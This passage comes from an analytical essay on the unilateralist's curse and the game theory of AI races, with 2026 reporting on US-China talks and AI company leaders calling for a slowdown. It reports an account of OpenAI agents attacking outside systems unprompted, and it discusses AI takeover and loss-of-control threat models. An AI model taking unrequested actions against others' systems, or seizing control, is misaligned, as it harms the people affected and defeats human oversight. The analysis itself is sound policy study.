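This gives a g of about 0.15, so each scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas described the same pattern in their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), using a green light that is right 75% of the time. Several agents do better if they sometimes ignore the light, and they should ignore it more often as their number grows.

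The next table shows what happens with different numbers of scientists.

| Scientists | Bad result published, if all are naive | Bad result published, if all are rational | Good result kept secret, if all are rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 14% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 42% | 19% |

Naive scientists become almost certain to publish a bad result as their number grows, while for rational scientists the chance levels off at about 42%. Averaged over good and bad results, a group of 15 rational scientists makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, compared with 25% if any one of them decided for the group. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

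The limit depends on how confident people need to be before they act. Suppose fifteen scientists have impressions that are 95% accurate, and they want to be 90% sure before publishing because they consider wrongful publication nine times as bad as wrongful silence. Rational scientists would publish a bad result about 4% of the time, compared with 54% for scientists who simply follow their impressions. The rational scientists would also keep a good result secret 43% of the time.

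### Whether people reason this way

A jury that must be unanimous to convict is like the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because any one juror can block a conviction. A vote to acquit changes the outcome only if everyone else votes guilty, which suggests that the others saw evidence of guilt. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* explains that jurors who reason this way may convict more innocent people than they would under majority rule.

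In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory on juries of three and six people. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, whereas the theory predicts more. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, also found jurors voting this way, but generally less often than predicted. In Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics*, many participants voted consistently with the theory in several versions of the jury game but mostly did not in another.

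These votes may not reflect the reasoning in the theory. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, suggest that a juror might vote guilty just to avoid being the one person who decides the outcome. They designed an experiment to rule out such explanations. A participant and two computers voted on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of red and blue balls, and the participant won $2 if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. They always voted red when it was red, but sometimes also voted red when it was blue. The participant knew these rules. The participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so the best choice was always to vote blue.

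Without feedback, 79% of participants failed to vote this way after several rounds, and 50% failed even with detailed feedback. Other participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% of them failed to draw the right conclusion. When those who had succeeded then had to vote without seeing the computers' votes, 79% failed. Most people could learn from votes they had seen, but did not work out how others must have voted for their own vote to count.

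This is somewhat encouraging for real decisions, where people can often see that nobody has acted yet. A scientist who knows that ten other laboratories have had the same result for years and kept quiet has direct evidence of their views. If she doesn't know who else has it, the other laboratories' silence could just mean they never found it.

Telling people when their decision will matter also helps. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review a similar experiment in which about 15% of participants voted optimally. The share rose to 54% when the instructions explained that a participant's vote would count only if the computers disagreed. A journal or funding body could similarly ask researchers whether they would still publish if everyone else with the same finding had decided not to.

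Participants in auction experiments have made similar mistakes. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports the results of a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman. Where naive reasoning should lead people to bid too much, they bid 3.78 on average, while a fully rational bidder would bid about 3.00. Where it should lead them to bid too little, they bid 0.74 on average instead of about 1.00. Where naive and rational bidders should bid the same amount, the average was 2.03, close to the correct 2.00. The participants therefore seem to have overlooked what a successful bid would reveal, rather than just liking to bid high.

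Companies with a lot of money at stake did better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied bids for US offshore oil and gas leases from 1954 to 1970. The companies knew about the winner's curse, and their bids largely matched the theory for tracts with more than six potential bidders. On less competitive tracts, they overestimated the value and bid too much.

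### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that altruists in this situation follow a principle of conformity. Each should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often. One way is to share information and arguments before deciding, although this may be impossible if the information itself is the danger.

Agents who cannot communicate can require a higher estimate of an action's value before they take it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the values of possible actions vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them, each of four agents should act only if their estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. This cuts the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance that somebody takes one worth +1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can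 usually do such calculations, because human reasoning is limited and the value of a real action is seldom a single, easily compared number.

People can also keep their own opinions but let someone else make the decision. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent act, would reduce the risk to that of a single agent, which is 16% in the first row of the earlier table. A majority vote among five agents would reduce it to 3%. Agents who cannot hold a vote can imagine one and abide by the likely result. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar.

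It can be hard to decide who should take part in a vote. Two of the three people able to act might favour acting, while nearly all of the millions it would affect are opposed. It also seems unfair to include a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result, when others will respect it. The principle also restrains people who want to block an action. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic government decides for all, so a government that is alone in objecting has some reason to give way.

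Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem already. He thinks a single city would be very unlikely to start cooling the planet against the wishes of the rest of the world, even if it could afford to. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has not built these protections. He gives future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

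The main objection is that the principle seems to condemn people who are now admired for acting alone. The 2013 working paper admits that it seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing for the argument. The 2016 version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably opposed doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and lack of funding already hold people back, and that another reason to conform would slow progress. It also argues that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the danger in areas that need particular caution, such as weapons technology.

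Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive respect for authority, which has since weakened in science. Some of the examples also fall outside their model, in which everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. A commenter on the essay points out that Galileo and the Church had different values, as did Ellsberg and many of the officials who kept the papers secret.

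A list of heroes who acted alone leaves out those who acted alone and failed, so it cannot show how often acting alone turns out well. Even a good average would not be very reassuring if one of the failures could be a pandemic. The objection is stronger against applying the principle to every kind of decision than against applying it to irreversible actions.

### How much naivety is enough?

The argument holds even if only some agents are naive. If ten of the twenty agents in the first table follow their own impressions and the other ten never act, the chance that somebody carries out the action with a value of −1 is still 82%. With five naive agents it is 58%, and with two it is 29%. The argument can therefore assume only that at least a few of the people able to act will trust their own judgement. This assumption is weak, and the experiments on individuals support it well. A critic who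 denied it would have to claim that nearly everyone reasons carefully about the others' silence, or that laws and institutions restrain nearly everyone who doesn't.

The assumption about the size of people's errors is much harder to justify for a catastrophe. If the true value is −3 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, twenty naive agents have only a 3% chance of causing a disaster. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance is 75%, and it is still 50% if only ten of them are naive. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that informed, well-meaning people could be very wrong about the particular technology.

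The oil companies are the best evidence that organizations can learn to avoid such mistakes, but they bid on hundreds of leases and could find out afterwards what each was worth. A laboratory that publishes instructions for making a pandemic virus may not get to learn from repeated attempts.

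## Race arguments: what rivals must want or fear

A developer who understands the danger of AI may still cut precautions for fear that a rival will get ahead. Testing a model for months, filtering its answers and delaying its release all take time and money, so a company or country that skips these steps can move faster. Its rivals then have a reason to skip them too, which, according to the race argument, can end in catastrophe.

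The race argument requires at least two competitors who respond to each other, whereas a single attacker can release a pathogen. It also assumes that precautions slow developers down and that skipping them is dangerous. It doesn't require anyone to want a disaster or underestimate the risk of one. What the competitors must want or fear depends on what each would do if it knew the other would hold back.

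### Two games

Suppose two rivals each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows one rival's payoffs in two standard games, and the other's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| Game | Choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
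| Stag hunt | Race | 2 | 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to represent the view that countries should race to build AGI. A country gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

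The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies it to states that would all like to disarm. Each side most wants joint restraint, so it races only if it fears that its rival will.

Whether fear justifies racing depends on q, the chance that the rival races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − q) + q, so racing is better once q is above 50%. Suppose instead that being left behind would be a disaster, so that holding back alone is worth −8 rather than 0. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − q) − 8q on average, and racing is better once q is above 10%. In that case, even a country that would gain nothing by getting ahead of a peaceful rival should race if it thinks there is a 20% chance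 that the rival is racing.

A race argument can therefore assume that rivals fear losing rather than want to win, but only if it also makes a strong claim about the stakes. The 10% threshold requires that being left behind is nine points worse than racing alongside the rival, while joint restraint is only one point better than racing alone. Such a large loss is plausible if the winner could dominate everyone else for good, but much less plausible if the loser would only sell fewer subscriptions.

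One condition covers both games. Let a be what a side gains by racing against a rival that holds back, and f what it gains by racing against a rival that races. Racing is better when

(1 − q) × a + q × f > 0

In the prisoner's dilemma, a is 1 and f is 2, so the condition holds for any q. In the stag hunt, a is −1, and f is 1 in the ordinary version and 9 in the version with a calamity. The race argument must assume at least that two or more rivals would each rather race than be left behind, and that each is either ambitious enough or frightened enough to satisfy the condition. Because either motive can be enough, this is a weaker assumption than ambition alone or fear alone.

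The version of the race argument based on fear still needs evidence about what rivals believe. In a stag hunt, it is stable for both sides to hold back, and also for both to race, because in either case neither side gains by changing course alone. Two countries with the same preferences could end up in either situation, depending on what each expects the other to do.

### How dangerous AI would have to be

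A country might not want to race even if its rival holds back, because it could lose control of the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this makes the contest to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, puts numbers on the idea. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both suffer a loss of D. When the chance of losing control is k, racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − k)W − kD. This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, once k exceeds

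W / (W + D)

In this model, the game changes at a 10% chance of losing control if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety efforts, who wrote that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". The model's threshold reaches 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

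A stag hunt makes an agreement possible, but the sides may still need a great deal of trust. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of losing control is 11%, just above the point where the game becomes a stag hunt. Each side should then hold back only if the rival's chance of racing is below about 10%. That limit rises to 56% if the chance of losing control is 20%, and to 89% if the chance is 50%. The post correctly notes that making defeat worse never turns this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse defeat does lower the limit. If losing the race were five times as bad as winning it is good, the limit at a 20% chance of losing control would fall from 56% to 29%.

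These results also depend on whose gains and losses count. One commenter noted that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might gain an extremely long life by building it quickly. The post's author replied that heads of AI companies might well think this way but that government decision-makers do not. An argument that relies on this motive therefore rests on a strong assumption about a few people.

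Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

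(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 80, or 20. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 20 and in a stag hunt if it is above 20. Either way, a country should accelerate if it is sure that its rival will, because the model assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If the second country added more than 20 to the cost, holding back would be better even against a rival that was certain to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

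Restraint can be easier to sustain when the game is repeated. In each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and each country can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating in every later round. Suppose that the shared loss is 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, and that the pace doesn't affect the benefits the countries receive before AGI. A country that accelerates first gains an advantage worth 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds in the next round, but it incurs the loss of 10 whenever AGI arrives. Restraint therefore holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%. With a shared loss of 2, the chance has to be below 10%.

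A round lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice cheating and respond. Better inspection shortens each round, which makes cooperation easier even if neither side trusts the other more. Believing that AGI is only months away makes cooperation harder, because a side that cheats might win before the other could respond.

### The "Racing to the precipice" model

Real developers can choose how careful to be, not just whether to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI.

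Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

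Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The model gives the equilibrium safety levels, which teams might reach gradually as each lowers its precautions a little in response to the others.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium for n teams is

s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. The next table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. It also covers cases where the teams know more.

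| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every column. So does having more teams, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

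Less intuitively, the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, itself included. When they all know every team's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. A team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster, and a team level with its closest rival takes no precautions. Whenever teams know at least their own capability, the most capable team still wins, so cutting safety adds danger without changing the winner.

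In the model, mild enmity among many teams can be as dangerous as bitter enmity between two, so having more teams allows a weaker assumption about motives. If μ is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, two teams cut precautions only if their enmity is above 0.5. With ten teams, any enmity above 0.1 is enough.

However, the model still assumes that every team has the same enmity, works out the best response to the others and cannot make a binding agreement. The danger also depends on how much speed a team gains by being careless. When μ is high, carelessness adds little speed, and the risk falls. Amodei describes misuse filters that account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which suggests that at least some precautions are cheap, though others may cause long delays.

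### Is insecurity enough?

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. John Herz gave the problem its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and what Herz calls a "vicious circle" can begin even if no group wants conquest.

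Jervis developed the idea by asking why countries that are content with the status quo cannot agree to preserve it. A government may trust its neighbour today but cannot know who will lead that neighbour in ten years. It may also want to control land or resources abroad as a safeguard. Many of the ways a state can protect itself also threaten others. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off German trade.

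Fear can even keep planners from noticing that restraint is an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo discussed what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Jervis thinks that the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate small upheavals in Europe because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait until an aggressor had revealed its aims. The same disagreement arose over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters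 predicted catastrophe. In terms of the stag hunt, they disagreed about whether the payoff for holding back alone was around 0 or around −8.

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in the 1990s that insecurity alone cannot explain conflict. If every state wanted only to be safe, and every state knew this, none would need to arm. On his view, states have reason to fear each other only if some are aggressive or are suspected of being aggressive.

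Given this objection, the fearful version of the race argument needs a premise about where the fear comes from, but that premise can still be weak, because a small chance of meeting an aggressor may be enough to frighten everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of possible rivals would race no matter what. Another 20% are nervous and race if they see more than a 5% chance that the other side will. A further 25% race if the chance is above 25%, and the remaining 45% race if it is above 50%. The aggressive 10% are enough to make the nervous group race, which raises the chance of facing a racer to 30%. The next group then races too, which raises the chance to 55%, and so everyone races. If only 4% were aggressive, nobody else would be frightened enough to join them.

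Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, replied to the pessimists that peaceful states can often prove their intentions by making sacrifices that an aggressor would refuse to make, such as withdrawing troops or accepting inspections. Suppose a government believes there is a 60% chance that its rival is bent on racing. The rival then makes a concession that 90% of peaceful states but only 20% of aggressive ones would make. The chance that it is bent on racing falls to 25%. That is below the 50% threshold for restraint in the ordinary stag hunt, but above the 10% threshold in the version where being left behind has a payoff of −8. A second such concession would reduce the chance to about 7%, below both thresholds, if it is independent evidence.

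Such signals could work less well for AI than for troops or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often inaccurate. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarizes Jervis's view that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell the two apart. An AI system that finds flaws in software could be used for either attack or defence. Kydd's signals also reveal only what a government wants now, so they do not resolve Jervis's worry about its successors.

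### When one developer breaks a pact

The misuse argument can be enough with only the assumption that at least one person will act. A race argument requires a further assumption, because one developer's decision to race does not produce a race unless the others respond.

Suppose ten developers agree to keep certain precautions, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 90% chance that nobody breaks the pact, each developer would have to be about 99% reliable. If each were 95% reliable, a pact between two developers would hold 90% of the time, while one among a hundred would hold less than 1% of the time.

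The chance of a race can be lower than the 40% chance that somebody breaks the pact. If the other developers can tolerate one cheat, the pact fails only when two or more break it, which has a 9% chance of happening. The risk also depends on how the others react to the first breach. If each of the nine others has a 5% chance of following a lone cheat, there is a 63% chance that none of them will, but if each has a 50% chance, at least one almost certainly will.

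Developers may also break their promises together. A war scare, a collapse in funding or a change of government policy could push all of them to cut precautions at once. If there were a 5% chance of such an event and the pact could fail in no other way, it would have a 95% chance of holding, but any failure would involve every developer.

An argument that relies only on "at least one will race" can assume instead that a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe alone. It then doesn't require a race, since the other nine could keep every promise and still suffer the consequences. This argument has the same form as the one about well-meaning people who misjudge a risk, and it rests on the strong technological premise that one developer can build a dangerous system and the nine careful ones can't stop it or defend against it.

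### The case for racing

Some people accept that a race would be dangerous and still want their own country to win it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view. They are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to dominate the world), that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or is likely to.

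If all four are true, holding back could be disastrous. In the stag hunt where being left behind is worth −8, if the rival has a 90% chance of racing, then racing is worth 1.1 on average and holding back is worth −6.9. A government in this position could choose to race without being ambitious or indifferent to safety.

Supporters also doubt that a treaty could change the rival's behaviour. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that an agreement would be very unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. By the time others noticed, the cheating country's AI systems might already be improving themselves. Ash adds that a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing them and can retaliate if someone else does, but a country that has lost the race to superintelligence may be unable to.

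The most interesting argument for racing is that gaining a lead could make AI safer. Aschenbrenner wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and devote more work to keeping its AI under control. *Racing to the precipice* gives this some support. In its model, when everyone knows every team's capability and enmity is 1, increasing the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%.

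But the lead in that model is in capability, and a country that gets ahead by dropping precautions has already given up some of the safety it hoped to gain. Its rival can also follow the same advice, and they cannot both have a large lead. The argument then rests on the strong assumption that the winner's leaders would choose to slow down once they no longer feared being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do this, and say it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not starting a war to prevent an American victory.

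Supporters also make two arguments that do not depend on beating a rival. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may also need more capable AI systems, both to study and as assistants, before they can learn to control such systems. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research as well.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of these assumptions for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is against a country's own interest. They begin with five dangers that a race would make worse:

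- an AI system with aims of its own takes control
- a person or group misuses an obedient system to dominate others
- a country goes to war to stop a rival from winning
- rapid changes undermine society until it collapses
- people gradually hand power to AI systems because competition rewards it

Making AI obedient would remove only the first of the five dangers. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23%, and perfect technical control of AI would reduce it only to 19%. The other four dangers call for treaties, laws and public debate, which a faster AI system cannot speed up much.

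Racing would also weaken the safety research that its supporters rely on. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a system is dangerous, which achieves little if no one is willing to stop when a system fails the test. The loss of time is a good reply to the claim that safety research needs powerful models, since the research may need time with those models just as much.

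Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. A country might need to be far ahead to gain a decisive advantage, and rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing its model or sabotaging its data centres. If its AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, its lead could grow, but humans would also be more likely to lose control of the systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, because better security or rapid gains in efficiency could still produce a large lead.

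They make their case by changing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in three steps. The dangers of a race lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. Doubts about the prize lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of working together raise the payoff when both sides hold back from 3 to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt.

The argument depends mostly on the last step. After the first two, holding back and racing both have a payoff of 3 against a rival that holds back, while racing has a payoff of 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races, so even a tiny chance that the rival will race is a reason to race. Once the last step raises the payoff of joint restraint to 5, holding back is better as long as the rival's chance of racing is below 67%. If being left behind had a payoff of −8 instead of 0, the limit would be only 18%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers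 not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order, but a frightened government cannot work out what to do from the order alone.

Rendall and colleagues argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country's own choice affects the odds. An American race could convince Chinese leaders that they have to race too. They think even talk of a race could have this effect, and say it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. The argument is persuasive when a rival's leaders are undecided, but less so when they would race out of ambition or treat restraint as an opportunity.

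The case against racing therefore assumes that enough leaders on each side recognise the shared danger, believe that the others recognise it, and will accept inspections that could reveal some of their secrets. These assumptions are much stronger than the assumption that two rivals fear being left behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Cold War cooperation between the superpowers as evidence that rivals can meet such conditions, and suggest sanctions to make cheating less attractive.

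Threats are another way to make racing less attractive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence. Countries would then have less to gain from racing alone, and the plan wouldn't require much trust. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hidden sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, countries might have to threaten missile strikes on data centres, and a mistake about what a rival was building could lead to nuclear war.

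A country can also reduce the harm from being behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If such preparations raised the payoff for holding back alone from −8 to 0, a government in the earlier stag hunt could tolerate a 50% chance, rather than a 10% chance, that its rival was racing. It would not have to trust its rival more, but the preparations would have to work against weapons that do not exist yet.

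## How companies and governments have behaved under competition

The race argument can assume either that rivals race by default, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or that they race when afraid, as in the stag hunt. The second assumption is weaker, because anyone who races by default will also race when afraid. A frightened government that races is consistent with both assumptions, so only the conduct of rivals who have little to fear can show whether rivals race by default.

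Public statements are poor evidence either way. A president can promise voters a victory out of a desire to dominate the world or only out of fear of domination by others, and a company can praise caution without acting cautiously.

### The United States and China

American officials talk about AI as a contest to win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

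American AI policy has been less consistent than the slogans. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced computer chips, and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In early 2025 it also targeted all its recently hired employees for dismissal, which Rendall and colleagues say meant losing most of the federal staff who worked on AI. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to do either. Supporters of the chip sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but that is a reason to sell only if falling behind would not be catastrophic.

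The evidence on China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that treat China as a threat.

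Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that points the other way, with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence and some Americans noticing. Both talk and silence are weak evidence about whether a country is racing, because a government racing in secret would try to look as if it were not. The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody has shown China to be racing, but it doesn't show that China isn't. This uncertainty may be enough for the fearful version of the race argument, since American leaders who believe China is racing have a reason to speed up whether or not it is.

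The US and Chinese governments have taken small steps towards cooperation. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, which planned their next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

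A government determined to win could accept all of this, since a telephone line does not slow its research. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of what either side wants. It could still make a race less likely by helping each government find out quickly whether an alarming event was an accident.

### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He proposes a single principle for all nations, that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027.

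Technical advice supported Burnham's position. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The proposal is a counterexample to the claim that every government wants to race. It is weaker evidence about the United States and China, the governments that matter most to the argument, because Britain would give up less than they would by slowing down. The principle is also easy to endorse. Xi has already said something close to it, and a government could sign such a deal in good faith and still race if it believed it would stay in control.

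### Company leaders who want to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement that progress may soon have to slow, although no company could risk slowing down by itself.

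Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

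Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with their rival, the head of Anthropic, the same day. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

An article in Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as expecting that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If its leaders mean this, they are not racing by default. Like players in a stag hunt, they prefer to cooperate if others do, which fits the claim that rivals race when afraid.

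Companies may also support a slowdown out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front may want everyone to slow down because it would keep its lead, and any company may welcome a break from expensive competition.

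A chief executive's public support for a slowdown may be weak evidence that he would slow down if his rivals did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all chief executives are sincere, meaning that they would slow down if their rivals did. If 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the others would express support in public, hearing one do so raises the chance that he is sincere from 50% to just 53%. If 40% of the sincere ones but only 10% of the others would pause a training run without waiting for rivals, seeing a company pause would raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

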